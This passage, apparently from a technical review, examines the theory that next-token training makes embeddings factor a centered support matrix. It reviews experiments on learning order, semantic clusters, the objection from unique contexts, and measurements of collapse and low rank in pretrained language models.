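This matrix is proportional to S̃ if all contexts are equally common and each has the same number of equally frequent next tokens. Otherwise, its directions and their order can differ from those of S̃. In the original corpus of twelve examples, it contains the contrast between mat and sofa, which S̃ lacks. That contrast starts growing at a rate of 0.167, compared with 0.289 for the contrast between furniture and verbs. These rates equal the values of λ at which the penalized model first makes each distinction.

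Frequencies can reverse the order in which concepts are learned. Suppose that in the six-context example, the mat-only and sofa-only contexts each make up 30 percent of the corpus and the other four make up 10 percent each, with even odds wherever two words can follow. The contrast between mat and sofa then grows at a rate of 0.30 and the broad contrast at 0.23, although the support matrix S̃, which governs the limit, is unchanged. So a model trained with cross-entropy can start to separate two very common words before it separates the larger groups.

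The experiments with cross-entropy do show that broad distinctions are learned first. In a simulation with free embeddings, Zhao and Thrampoulidis tracked the singular values of the logit matrix. The values that ended up largest began to grow earliest, and all of them kept growing without changing their order by size.

They also trained a two-layer transformer with 128-dimensional embeddings on the organism sentences. For each context, they recorded which support set the model's prediction matched, and they compiled the results in a confusion matrix, a table of true classes against predicted ones. By epoch 20 (an epoch is one pass through the data), the model had learned the broad classes of animals and plants. It learned finer ones, such as "lives in water" and "reproduces with pollen", between epochs 40 and 200. This order fits the prediction, but many accounts of learning would predict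 the same order, because the dataset has a clean hierarchy built into it and the broad categories have the most possible next words.

The third test trained a three-layer convolutional network to classify handwritten digits from two common classes with 100 images each and two rare classes with 10 each. The singular values of the centered support matrix are 10 for the contrast between the common classes, 7.4 for the contrast between common and rare classes, and 3.2 for the contrast between the rare classes. After 13 training steps, the network classified the common digits correctly but misclassified the rare ones. At step 55 it confused only the two rare classes with each other, and by step 60 it made no errors.

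This agrees with the predicted order. Here the support matrix also gives the right early growth rates for cross-entropy, since every image has one label and equal weight. But for the same reason, the test can't separate the effect of the support matrix from that of frequency. Common classes contribute more to the gradient, so one would expect the network to learn them sooner anyway.

Zhao and Thrampoulidis show that, for squared loss with imbalanced one-hot labels, giving each example from a common class a suitably smaller weight makes all the singular values equal, so the model learns every contrast at the same time. Zhao's thesis presents this as a way to speed up the learning of underrepresented features. The result also confirms that the weight of each context, which in next-token prediction is always its frequency, affects the order of learning.

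If the labels are one-hot and balanced from the start, all the singular values are equal, so the theory predicts neither an order of learning nor any groups. It therefore doesn't explain how a model still learns that "red" is closer to "blue" than to "circle", a puzzle described in *Beyond Co-occurence*.

### Clusters in TinyStories and Wikipedia text

To look for categories in ordinary text, Zhao and Thrampoulidis built two datasets, one from TinyStories and one from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Each has a vocabulary of 1,000 tokens and 10,000 contexts. They chose frequent contexts of two to six tokens, so that short contexts and their extensions both appear, as they do in full training.

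They combined the strongest concepts, five to seven in most of their examples, and drew a word cloud for each sign pattern, with more typical words in larger type. The TinyStories clouds they present contain past-tense verbs, present-tense verbs, prepositions and proper names. Those from WikiText-2 contain months, numbers, units of measurement, and a mixture of prepositions and conjunctions.

The researchers computed the support matrix from the text and obtained the word patterns from its singular value decomposition, without using a language model. The clusters therefore show that the support matrix contains linguistic categories. Whether a trained model has the same categories depends on how closely its embeddings follow the matrix, which this experiment does not test.

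They also clustered the words with k-means, a standard method that groups points by distance. They used the five strongest concepts and 32 clusters for TinyStories, and six concepts and 64 clusters for WikiText-2. In TinyStories, this again produced clusters of past-tense verbs and proper names.

K-means groups points by distance, which doesn't change when we rotate the axes, so it would find the same clusters with any other set of perpendicular directions spanning the same space. The categories therefore seem to come from the space that the strongest concepts span together, and the individual singular directions may have no special role.

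Another experiment paired clusters of words with clusters of contexts that have the same signs in the top five concepts. Contexts ending in phrases such as "want to" or "have to" matched a cluster of infinitive verbs, and contexts with "was so" or "was very" matched descriptive adjectives. These matches mostly follow from the algebra, because a context's entry in a concept is the sum of the entries of its next tokens, divided by σₖ. If all the tokens that follow "want to" have the same sign pattern, the context must have that pattern too.

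### GPT-2 without a support matrix

Most categories in the two small datasets are grammatical, which Zhao and Thrampoulidis attribute to the small samples and simple contexts. To test whether richer data lead to richer categories, they used GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. Building and factoring the support matrix for its training text would have taken too much computation, so they worked backwards from the model's embeddings.

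According to the theory, W = UΣ^½Rᵀ and H = RΣ^½Qᵀ, where the columns of R are perpendicular axes in the embedding space. The researchers decomposed GPT-2's output matrix W to get R, Σ and the left singular vectors, which they took as the word patterns U.

For the contexts, they took 50,000 passages of 11 tokens from OpenWebText, an open recreation of GPT-2's training corpus. Cutting each passage after its first token, its second and so on up to the tenth gave 500,000 contexts. They ran these through GPT-2, collected the context embeddings in H, and computed

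Q = HᵀRΣ^(−½).

In words, they projected each context embedding onto the axes they had found in W and divided each coordinate by √σₖ.

The formula gives the right context patterns if GPT-2's embeddings have the predicted form, so it assumes the link between words and contexts and can't serve as evidence for it. Even if a network's word and context embeddings used different axes, the formula would return signed numbers by which one could sort the contexts. One could test the link by checking whether the columns of the resulting Q are perpendicular, as singular vectors must be.

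Wolfe and Caliskan (2022), in *Contrastive Visual Semantic Pretraining Magnifies the Semantics of Natural Language Representations*, describe GPT-2's contextualized embeddings as anisotropic, meaning they concentrate in some directions instead of spreading out evenly. This also complicates sorting by sign, because if all the embeddings share a large common component, most of them can have the same sign along an axis regardless of what they mean. Subtracting the average context embedding first would avoid this.

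The paper's GPT-2 word clouds show clusters of words for patterns over four, five and six concepts, and Zhao and Thrampoulidis report that the clusters are interpretable. But they can't attribute this to the support matrix, because they did not compute it. GPT-2 also uses W as its table of input embeddings, so some of the structure in W may reflect what words do as inputs.

### What the word clouds can establish

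The researchers judged the clusters by eye. They showed those from four and five concepts for TinyStories, and from five and six for WikiText-2, because these looked the most interpretable. They don't expect every sign pattern to have a meaning, and they see this selectivity as an advantage over methods that force every word into a category, but it also means that an incoherent cluster never counts against the method.

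Each word cloud shows up to 40 words. With 1,000 words and five concepts, there are 32 patterns averaging about 31 words each, so a cloud can show an entire typical cluster. With GPT-2's much larger vocabulary, six concepts give 64 patterns averaging 785 tokens each, so a cloud shows at most about 5 percent of a typical cluster, and the rest could be far less coherent.

Clusters that consist almost entirely of months or past-tense verbs are very unlikely to be accidents, so the clouds show that some categories exist, but not how many of the patterns are coherent or that singular directions find categories better than other directions would. Nalagatla reports in *Bag of Dims* that the signs of a transformer's hidden dimensions carry semantic content without any rotation, across seven models for language, images and sound. Keeping the signs but setting every magnitude to 1 preserved 60 to 93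 percent of top-5 next-token accuracy. If this result holds up, finding meaning in sign patterns is weak evidence for any particular choice of axes.

A random control would help show whether the singular axes add anything when words are sorted by sign pattern. One could rotate the strongest concepts at random within the space they span, sort the words again, and score both sets of clusters against a dictionary of parts of speech. In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues challenge another prominent paper on the geometry of concepts by arguing that random substitutes can produce similar results.

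### Comparison with latent semantic analysis

Researchers were reading meaning from singular vectors long before neural language models. Latent semantic analysis, which Scott Deerwester and colleagues introduced in 1990, starts from a table of how often each word occurs in each document. It computes the table's singular value decomposition and keeps only the components with the largest singular values, which gives similar vectors to words that occur in similar documents. Deerwester and colleagues did not try to interpret the individual directions.

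Zhao and Thrampoulidis acknowledge this ancestry and see their contribution as explaining where the matrix comes from. In latent semantic analysis, a researcher chooses the table, how to weight the counts and how to factor it. In next-token prediction, they argue, the centered support matrix and its singular value decomposition result from training. The argument is strongest in the limit of a vanishing penalty, where theorems support it, and weaker for the order of learning, where the researchers supplied the matrix themselves.

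The two methods can agree even though only one uses counts. In the twelve-example corpus, the contrast between mat and sofa is the weakest of the three layers of the frequency matrix P, with a singular value of 0.5. If latent semantic analysis treats the contexts as documents and keeps two layers, it discards this one, and contexts A and B become identical, as they are in the support matrix.

The two methods disagree when the frequencies are more extreme. If the odds of mat to sofa are 99 to 1 in context A and 1 to 99 in B, the contrast between the two words has a singular value of 0.98. Latent semantic analysis with two layers then keeps this contrast and drops the weaker pattern for ran and slept, while S̃ stays the same and still places A and B in the same direction. Since both methods can find groups of related words, we can't tell from word clouds alone which matrix a trained model has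 factored. We could tell from pairs of contexts like A and B, which have equal support sets but very different frequencies.

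## What happens when every context is unique

Two contexts can have partly overlapping support sets only if at least one of them has several next tokens, and for that it has to occur more than once. In real training data, most contexts don't. This is the basis of a serious objection to the theory:

1. Most contexts in language-model training are long, and long contexts almost never repeat.
2. A context that occurs once has one next token, so its label is one-hot.
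3. If all labels are one-hot, the predicted angle between two contexts depends only on whether the same token follows both, and on how many contexts each token follows.
4. Language models nevertheless represent similarities of meaning between contexts with different next tokens.

For example, suppose "vase" follows "Mary tripped and broke the", "cup" follows "in his anger John smashed the", and "Tuesday" follows "we are meeting again on". If every token follows the same number of contexts, the theory predicts that these three contexts will be equally far apart, even though two of them are about breaking things.

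Zhao and Thrampoulidis raise this objection themselves in *Structure Before Collapse*, which they wrote with Isabel Papadimitriou.

### How often contexts repeat

*N-gram Counts and Language Models from the Common Crawl* (Buck, Heafield and van Ooyen, 2014) reports the number of distinct word sequences in 975 billion tokens of English web text. Dividing the number of distinct sequences of *n* words by the number of distinct sequences of *n* − 1 words gives the average number of different next words per context.

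| Words in the context | Distinct contexts (billions) | Different next words per context |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 | 5.8 |
| 2 | 15.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 61.9 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 156.8 | 1.7 |

These averages give a phrase that occurs once the same weight as "of the". Most of the 2.6 billion distinct "words" must be misspellings, names and fragments, so the table understates the variety of words that follow common phrases. But it shows how quickly that variety falls, even in a corpus of this size.

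*Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG* (Merrill, Elazar and Smith, 2024) compares newly written Reddit posts and scientific texts with the Pile, a training corpus of 334 billion tokens. The Pile lacked 5 percent of the two-token sequences in the new texts and 98 percent of the ten-token sequences.

This also indicates how often sequences repeat within the corpus. *A Bit of Progress in Language Modeling* (Goodman, 2001) uses the Good–Turing formula to estimate the probability of unseen events. By this formula, the chance that the next sequence is new roughly equals the share of sequences in the corpus that occur only once. If the new texts resemble the Pile, nearly all ten-token sequences in the Pile are unique, apart from copied text.

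Copied text is common. A quarter of the Pile's validation documents share a 50-token sequence with the training data. But a copy usually repeats both the context and the token that follows it, so the label stays one-hot until the copies diverge.

In *Infini-gram*, Liu, Min and colleagues (2024) searched 360 billion tokens of the Pile for the longest match to the text before each token in held-out documents. The median match was six tokens long. For more than half of the tokens, the matched text had only one continuation in the corpus. That continuation was correct 75 percent of the time. In the other 25 percent of these cases, the actual next token had a count of zero after the matched text, even though the language allows it there.

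These figures overstate how often a model's contexts repeat. The researchers counted matches anywhere in the corpus, but a context in the theory is everything from the start of the training sequence up to the predicted token. Cutting 360 billion tokens into sequences of 2,048 gives only 176 million prefixes of each length. WikiText-103 has a comparable number of words, about 100 million, and *How much do language models copy from their training data?* (2021) found that 31 percent of three-word sequences in WikiText-103's test text did not appear in its training text. Many prefixes would then be unique after a few tokens. The first ten positions make up only 0.5 percent of a 2,048-token sequence, so the first premise of the objection holds for almost all predictions.

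### Three artificial languages

Where could semantic structure come from if no two labels overlap? Zhao and colleagues trained transformers on three artificial languages in which related contexts have different one-hot labels. The models predicted only the last token of each sequence, because predicting every token would have added short prefixes with soft labels. (An earlier version of the paper, *Beyond Co-occurence*, had one such setting.)

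| Language | Contexts | Labels | Layers | Embedding width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colors and shapes | 800 | 8 | 1–8 | 4–64 |
| Template grammar | 10,000 | 100 | 2–6 | 32–256 |
| Hierarchical grammar | 2,000 | 16 | 4–8 | 8–256 |

In the color-shape language, each context consists of a unique ID number, a color word and a shape word. For example, the label for "768, dark red, small circle" is RED_CIRCLE. Each of the two colors and four shapes has three variants, so no token simply means "red". Nothing in the labels themselves connects RED_CIRCLE with RED_SQUARE.

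The template grammar generates simple sentences with an ID, a subject, a verb and up to three adjectives before each noun, and the model predicts the object. Subjects and verbs each fall into ten classes, and each combination of subject class and verb class has its own class of objects, much as "the cat devoured the" suggests "tuna" rather than "cookie". The frequencies of the verb classes follow Zipf's law, with a few common and most rare, so the labels are imbalanced.

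In the hierarchical grammar, parentheses mark the tree structure of each sentence, and every token belongs to a semantic category. The last token must have the same category as the nearest token that c-commands it. Roughly, a token c-commands everything in the neighbouring branch of the tree, so the nearest c-commanding token can be at various distances from the end of the sentence. This rule determines the last token's category, but it doesn't seem to determine which token from that category appears. If so, a model can predict the exact token only by memorizing the sentence.

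### Comparing embeddings with two reference matrices

During training, the researchers computed the dot products between the last-layer embeddings of all pairs of contexts and compared this matrix with two others:

- The semantic matrix counts the latent categories two contexts share. In the color-shape language, the entry is 2 for two red circles, 1 for a red circle and a red square, and 0 for a red circle and a blue square.
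- The label matrix has a 1 for two contexts with the same label and a 0 otherwise. Apart from a shift and a change of scale, this is the ETF that neural collapse predicts. For the imbalanced template grammar, the researchers used SELI instead.

The score for each comparison is the Pearson correlation between the entries of the two matrices.

The two references are correlated because contexts with the same label also share every category. In the color-shape language, their correlation is 5/7, or about 0.71. A fully collapsed model would therefore still score 0.71 against the semantic matrix, so a drop from 1 to 0.71 can mean full collapse.

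To remove this overlap, Zhao and colleagues repeated the semantic comparison using only pairs with different labels. They also checked whether different-label pairs are more similar when they share a category. In a fully collapsed model with balanced labels, sharing a category would make no difference.

### Semantic structure appears and then fades

In all three languages, the correlation with the semantic matrix rose early in training and later fell, while the correlation with the label matrix kept growing. Both measures based on different-label pairs also rose and then fell, so the clustering of contexts with the same label does not fully explain the early pattern.

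The effect was strongest in the color-shape language, where some models came close to a semantic correlation of 1. In the largest model, the embeddings clearly followed the semantic pattern after 30 epochs but were much closer to the label pattern after 10,000.

Wider models generally reached a higher semantic correlation and then collapsed further, so a lack of dimensions doesn't seem to explain why a model groups red circles with red squares. Depth mattered less than width in the two grammars. Width affects the late phase partly because an ETF with eight labels needs seven dimensions, so it doesn't fit in a model of width 4 or 6.

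The late geometry departed from the prediction in both grammars. In the template grammar, some similarity between contexts with different labels remained after 10,000 epochs, and the pattern wasn't exactly SELI. The researchers suspect that the Zipfian frequencies made learning less stable. These frequencies also make the remaining pattern harder to interpret, because the angles in SELI depend on how common the labels are. Labels with the same verb class should be about equally common here, so some grouping by verb class could come from frequency alone.

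In the hierarchical grammar, the semantic correlation peaked later, and faint semantic blocks were still visible at the end. Models of width 8 and 16 kept the most semantic structure. Too few dimensions can't fully explain this, because an ETF with 16 labels fits in 15 dimensions. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the tree structure is harder to learn and may favor the simpler semantic arrangement. If the exact last token is random within its category, that would also slow the change, since memorizing 2,000 arbitrary choices takes longer than learning a rule.

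The result also depends on the layer, with the label pattern generally strongest near the output. In the color-shape language, earlier and intermediate layers could keep the semantic pattern after the last layer had begun to collapse. In the two grammars, however, both patterns were often strong in the upper layers.

### The spherical bag-of-words model

The unconstrained features model can't produce the early phase because it ignores the words in a context. Zhao and colleagues therefore propose a model that builds each context embedding from its tokens. If e(t) is an input vector for token t, the context embedding is

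h = Σ e(t) / ‖Σ e(t)‖,

where the sum runs over the tokens in the context. The division gives every context embedding length 1, as a rough imitation of layer normalization. The logits are Wh, as before. This is the spherical bag-of-words model, so called because it ignores word order and puts all context embeddings on a sphere.

The researchers prove two theorems for a simplified version of the color-shape language, with one token per color and shape, K labels and m contexts per label. They fix the output matrix W so that its rows w(c) form an ETF and train only the input vectors.

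Theorem 1 describes the first step of gradient descent. It assumes that, up to a small error, the initial predictions are uniform, the sums Σ e(t) have the same length for all contexts, and each context embedding is perpendicular to the word embedding of its own label. The error must be much smaller than 1/√K, and m must be greater than 1. For a context with label k, the step then changes the sum by an amount approximately proportional to

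w(k) + m Σ s(k, c) w(c),

where the second sum runs over all labels c, and s(k, c) is the number of attributes that labels k and c share.

The semantic structure comes from the second term. Every red context pulls the vector for "red" toward its own label. The representation of a red circle is a sum that includes this vector, so it moves toward the labels of all red things, and likewise toward the labels of all circles. The red circle's ID vector moves only toward RED_CIRCLE, but just one context pulls on it. With m = 5, as in one of the researchers' simulations, 20 contexts pull on "red" and 10 on "circle".

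We can compute the angles after this step if the initial vectors are negligibly small. With m = 5, contexts that share only a color have a cosine of 0.40, those that share only a shape have −0.10, and those that share neither have −0.70. These cosines have a correlation of 0.96 with the semantic matrix and 0.62 with the label matrix. An attribute that occurred equally often with every label would contribute nothing, because the vectors w(c) add up to zero. The early geometry therefore reflects only the shared words that help predict the label.

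Under Theorem 2, if gradient descent reaches a global minimum, contexts with the same label have identical embeddings, and the embeddings of contexts with different labels form an ETF. The proof depends on the ID tokens, which give each context its own vector that can move its embedding anywhere without affecting the others. The loss is then a sum of separate terms, one per context, and each term is smallest when the embedding points toward its label's row in W.

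Color and shape vectors alone could not produce this arrangement. Adding one of two color vectors to one of four shape vectors gives sums that span at most five dimensions, and an ETF with eight labels needs seven. The ID vectors have to supply the remaining dimensions, and their weaker gradients may explain why the collapse comes late. But the theorems cover only the first step and the limit, so they don't predict how long the semantic phase lasts.

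The collapse requires normalization. The researchers remark, without a proof, that the ordinary bag-of-words model keeps its semantic structure even at convergence. For a fixed W, we can see this from the max-margin problem. Without normalization, longer embeddings keep lowering the loss, and the most efficient way to lengthen them is through vectors that many contexts share. With m = 5, the max-margin solution has cosines of 0.36 for a shared color, −0.06 for a shared shape and −0.67 for neither, compared with −0.14 for all three in the ETF. On the sphere, length is fixed, so the model can lower the loss only by correcting the directions.

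In simulations with 40 contexts, both phases appeared whether the researchers fixed W or trained it, although training W delayed the change. They found the same two phases on the full color-shape language with 800 contexts. The effect therefore does not require attention or depth.

Ordinary text, however, has no ID tokens. A long context is unique because of its combination of ordinary words, and a corpus has far more contexts than the vocabulary has tokens. A bag-of-words model can't place all of those contexts freely, so the proof of Theorem 2 doesn't apply. A transformer might compute something like an ID from the combination of words, but this is presumably harder than reading an ID token. Collapse was also weaker in the hierarchical grammar, whose sentences have no IDs, than in the color-shape language.

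### Replies to the objection

The objection does not account for the beginning of each sequence, where contexts repeat and soft labels are common. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this, but leave open whether the first ten or so tokens help the model form semantic representations or are too few to matter. In the unconstrained features model, every prefix has its own free vector, so short contexts could affect longer ones only through the shared word embeddings. A real network also uses the same weights for contexts of every length, so what it learns from "broke the" can shape how it represents a page of text that ends in those words. It is therefore plausible that short contexts help transformers form semantic representations of longer ones, but this explanation relies on the shared network weights, which the theory leaves out.

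Related contexts can also share statistics without being identical. Goodman observed that as contexts get longer, an exact repeat becomes less likely, but a context with most of the same words becomes more likely. If "show John a good" never occurred in the training text, "show Stan a good" can still help predict "time". The language models he studied could use such partial matches by skipping a word.

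In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) also rely on statistics coarser than exact contexts. These can provide plenty of evidence about similarity even when almost every full context is unique. For example, how often two months occur together in text depends only on the time between them. The researchers prove that this symmetry arranges the months in a circle in word embedding models, and report that their predictions match the representations in large language models. The circle persists even if they remove every sentence that mentions two months. They attribute this to a latent variable, presumably the time of year, that also affects how the months occur with other words.

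Other work suggests that neither repetition nor the loss explains every geometry. *Structure Before Collapse* cites a paper by Shahriar Noroozizadeh and colleagues, *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025), which reports that geometric structure appears when a model memorizes isolated facts without statistical redundancy. A plain lookup table would be just as compact and easier to find, and the paper leaves open why the model learns a geometry instead. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) examines modular arithmetic, where the answers have a natural circular order. It proves that an ETF has a lower cross-entropy than a circle when there are many labels and the vectors are equally long, so the label loss alone can't explain why a trained network would arrange the answers in a circle.

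Language models may never leave the semantic phase. A full collapse would require memorizing the next token after every context, but developers usually train on most of their text only once or a few times. I find this the most convincing reply, but it limits what the max-margin theory can explain. The early geometry in these experiments comes from words that contexts share, and the theory derives the later geometry, which erases it. If models never reach that later geometry, the theory would apply mainly to short, frequent contexts whose support sets overlap.

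The experiments don't establish that this happens in language models. All three used up to 10,000 passes over a small dataset, and Zhao and colleagues expect fresh data to change both the theory and the results. The number of passes may matter less for the early phase than for the collapse. Thirty epochs are 30 optimization steps in the color-shape language, where each step uses the full dataset, and about 600 in the template grammar. In the hierarchical grammar, semantic blocks were clear after 200 epochs, or about 800 steps. Pretraining has many more steps, though on a far harder task.

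Predicting one token per sequence is a more basic difference from real training. It lets the researchers show that semantic geometry can arise without overlapping labels, but it removes the short contexts that might matter in real training. The experiments therefore can't show how much of a language model's geometry comes from shared next tokens and how much from shared words in the contexts. Zhao and colleagues propose controlling the share of soft labels directly in future experiments.

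## Measurements on pretrained language models

Researchers have also measured the geometry of language models that nobody trained to the entropy bound, some with billions of parameters. Few of these studies set out to test the max-margin theory, and their results bear on three claims that are easy to confuse:

- **Similar predictions:** contexts with similar next-token distributions have nearby embeddings.
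- **Equal support:** contexts with the same support set align, whatever the frequencies of their next tokens.
- **Low rank:** a few patterns account for most of the logit matrix.

Only the claim about equal support is specific to the theory. Any model with a linear output layer makes similar predictions for contexts with nearly identical embeddings, so some link between distance and prediction is unavoidable. The rank of the logit matrix also cannot exceed the embedding width, whatever the training data.

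### What the theory predicts short of the bound

The small corpus can show how the claims about predictions and support differ. Mat and sofa follow context A with frequencies 3/4 and 1/4, and context B with frequencies 1/4 and 3/4. Only mat follows a new context D, "he unrolled the". The Fisher–Rao distance, a standard distance between probability distributions, depends only on the sum of √(p(z)p′(z)) over all tokens z. This sum is 0.87 both for A and B and for A and D. If the distance between predictions determined the angles, B and D would be equally close to A in angle.

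The theory predicts different angles, because A shares its support set with B but not with D. The balanced factorization of Lⁱⁿ + R · Lᵐᵐ gives these cosines:

| R | Loss above the entropy (nats) | cos(A, B), same support | cos(A, D), different support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| 10 | 0.00007 | 0.97 | 0.42 |
| limit | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |

The order reverses when the loss is roughly 0.1 nats above the bound, though the formula is only approximate at such small R. Pretrained models probably have a higher loss than this on all but short, frequent contexts.

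Partial alignment alone is therefore not evidence against the theory. The theory would be in doubt if, as a model fitted the frequencies of common contexts more closely, the cosines of same-support pairs did not rise relative to those of pairs like A and D.

### Grouping contexts by their next token

*Linguistic Collapse* is the usual starting point, although its models are small. Wu and Papyan trained 230 transformers with 3.4 to 205 million parameters on TinyStories, for at most ten epochs, and grouped the context embeddings by the token that came next in the text. These classes overlap because the same context can be followed by different tokens. For example, over half of the sequences start with "Once upon a time", but only three quarters of those continue with a comma.

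As the models got wider and trained for longer, the spread within each class shrank relative to the distances between class means, and the class means became more evenly spaced on a sphere. Both trends correlated with lower validation loss. To rule out model size as the cause, Wu and Papyan compared 21 copies of one two-layer model that differed only in the order of the training data. The evenness of the spacing still explained 49 percent of the variation in validation loss, and the spread within classes explained 19 percent.

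A weakness of Wu and Papyan's measure of spread is that it depends on the length of the vectors as well as their shape. It divides the usual ratio of variance to squared distance by a further squared distance, so doubling the length of every vector cuts the result to a quarter without changing the shape. Wu and Papyan also report that class means got longer with width and training, which would lower the measure by itself. *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (Abrahao, 2026) reports that a measure of this type produced a spurious trend with model size in an earlier version of that work.

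Abrahao also withdraws some earlier evidence for a simplex ETF. If K vectors have equal length after one subtracts their mean, the average cosine between pairs is always −1/(K − 1). For example, the vectors (1, 0), (1, 0), (−1, 0) and (−1, 0) have the same average cosine as the corners of a regular tetrahedron, −1/3, even though they form two pairs of identical vectors. An average cosine near the ETF value is therefore not evidence of an ETF. Wu and Papyan relied mainly on how much the cosines vary, which this objection does not affect.

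Neither result tests the claim about equal support, and the theory expects this kind of collapse to remain incomplete.

### How much variance remains within a class

Abrahao measured this spread in 14 pretrained models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 families, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The embeddings came from the layer before the last, on Wikipedia text. For each model, the total variance splits exactly into three shares:

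- 79 to 91 percent lies among contexts with the same next token;
- 4 to 13 percent lies among the class means of tokens in the same category, where clustering the class means supplied ten categories;
- 4 to 12 percent lies among the categories.

GPT-2 XL is an exception, with 69 percent within tokens and 28 percent among categories. The shares show no consistent trend with model size.

Complete subspace collapse can also produce numbers like these, so a large spread within classes can't count against the theory. In the perfectly symmetric case described earlier, with k next tokens per context, the share of variance within a next-token class is 1 − (V − k)/(k(V − 1)). This is 67 percent when k is 2 and the vocabulary has four tokens. For a large vocabulary it is close to 1 − 1/k, so support sets of 5 to 10 tokens would give 80 to 90 percent. The match with the measured range is probably a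 coincidence, since real support sets are far less symmetric.

The title of Abrahao's paper refers to a lower bound on the spread, which Abrahao proves for categories of two tokens. Suppose one of the two comes next. Let q be the model's probability that it is the first one, let q̄ be the average of q over contexts, and let I be the average KL divergence from q to q̄. If the two word embeddings are at most b apart, the average squared distance of the context embeddings from their mean is at least

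16 q̄(1 − q̄) I / b².

The proof starts from the fact that if I is positive, q must vary with the context. Because q changes by at most a quarter of any change in the difference between the two logits, the variance of that difference must be at least 16 times the variance of q. The difference is the dot product of the context embedding and a vector of length at most b, so it can vary only if the context embeddings do.

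For mat and sofa in contexts A and B, q is 3/4 or 1/4, q̄ is 1/2 and I is 0.131 nats. In the balanced factorization of the original small corpus, the two word embeddings are 1.48 apart, which gives a lower bound of 0.24. The actual value is 0.55 for every R. The bound rules out identical embeddings for A and B at any given b, but it allows the angle between them to shrink to zero as both get longer, so subspace collapse is compatible with the information floor.

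Abrahao then tested whether the spread of class means within a category rises with I in four of the pretrained models, using four ways of forming categories. It did in all 16 combinations of model and method, with rank correlations of 0.58 to 0.85 where there were more than ten categories. The total variance within a category showed no such relation. One model's values of I also predicted another model's spread, with a median correlation of 0.76 over the twelve ordered pairs of models, so the result isn't simply a restatement of one model's logits.

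The representations spread out where the predictions depend on context, which is good evidence for the claim about similar predictions. But the quantity I combines differences in how often tokens follow a context with differences in support, meaning which tokens can follow it at all. Reversing 3-to-1 odds between two tokens contributes 0.131 nats, while contexts that each allow only one of the two tokens contribute up to 0.693 nats.

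### Category structure during pretraining

With the artificial languages in *Structure Before Collapse*, semantic structure rose early in training and then faded. Abrahao looked for the same pattern in public checkpoints of Pythia by measuring the share of variance among categories. This share jumped between steps 32 and 64, peaked at 15 to 21 percent within the first thousand steps, and fell to about 6 percent between steps 4,000 and 32,000. It then rose again by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8 in four of six model sizes.

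Three of the four criteria that Abrahao fixed in advance held in a test on OLMo-2 1B. The share was 20 percent after about a billion training tokens, 8 percent after 21 billion, 12 percent after 1.3 trillion and 11 percent after 4 trillion.

The categories came from clustering the final checkpoint, which could favor structure that appears late in training, but grouping tokens by part of speech gave the same rise, fall and partial recovery. The recovery gives reason to doubt that semantic structure simply disappears during real pretraining. These results are only loosely comparable with those from the artificial languages, because Zhao and colleagues measured similarity between individual contexts with different labels, whereas Abrahao grouped the average embeddings of next tokens.

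### Angles and predictions across layers

Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models*, ran sets of a thousand Wikipedia passages through Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B. At every layer, they correlated the angular distances between representations with the symmetric KL divergence between the corresponding next-token distributions.

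At the fourth token from the end, which differs from passage to passage, the angles between representations had no relation to predictions in the early layers but correlated positively with them in roughly the last third of the layers. Euclidean distance showed no such correlation, and the angles showed no consistent correlation in passages with shuffled words.

On prompts such as "Two months from May is", they also turned the last token's representation toward the average direction for a different answer while keeping its length. In the late layers, this shifted the model's output toward the new answer. Changing only the length had almost no effect. Some of that contrast follows from the models' design, because the normalization before the output layer cancels any change in length at the end of the network.

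These experiments are evidence for the claim about similar predictions in models of realistic size. They don't isolate the effect of shared support, and using symmetric KL divergence makes that effect harder to isolate. In the example above, the symmetric KL divergence between A and D rises from 0.95 at R = 5 to 2.2 at R = 10, while the divergence between A and B stays at 1.1. A token that one context allows and the other excludes adds more to the divergence as the model learns to exclude it. A correlation between angle and symmetric KL could therefore come from shared support, similar frequencies, or both.

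The effect is concentrated in late layers, which is consistent with a theory that describes only the last layer. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, also find distinct phases across depth in eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They trained an affine map at each layer to predict the next token, then tracked the subspace the map relies on most. In the first phase, the layers build up a set of candidate tokens, and the share of positions where the eventual choice is the leading candidate rises from 20 to 35 percent. In the second, the layers concentrate the prediction on fewer candidates without using more dimensions. These results locate the predictive information but don't test any of the three claims, because the researchers chose the dimension of the subspace themselves.

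Distances between representations also depend on coordinates, as the earlier example of stretching one axis showed. To estimate how much this matters, Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, ran the same texts through ten models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters and ranked pairs of contexts by distance in each model. The average rank correlation between models was 0.88 for Fisher–Rao distances between next-token distributions and 0.61 for distances between last-layer representations.

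So models can agree closely on which contexts have similar continuations but much less on which have similar embeddings. Under the max-margin theory, training also selects the coordinates, and models with the same support matrix should end up with the same angles. The lower correlation doesn't refute this prediction, since the ten models had different support matrices, coming from seven training pipelines with four tokenizers, and none was near the limit the theory describes.

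### Low rank in pretrained models

Evidence for the theory's low-rank claim would have to show that there is more concentration than the embedding width alone imposes, and that the support matrix causes the excess.

In *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) studied a larger matrix of logits. Each row stands for an opening text, called a history. Each column stands for a possible continuation, called a future, paired with a token that might follow it. The entry is the token's logit after the history and the future, minus the average logit over the vocabulary. The model's width doesn't limit the rank of this matrix, because each future passes through the whole network again.

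The measurements used up to 10,000 histories and as many futures, with the 50 most likely tokens for each future. Low-rank matrices approximated the resulting matrix well in a wide range of models. This low-rank structure was absent at the start of OLMo-1b's training and emerged early in pretraining. It made it possible to write a prompt as a linear combination of unrelated or even nonsensical prompts, and to generate a coherent continuation by querying the model only on those other prompts.

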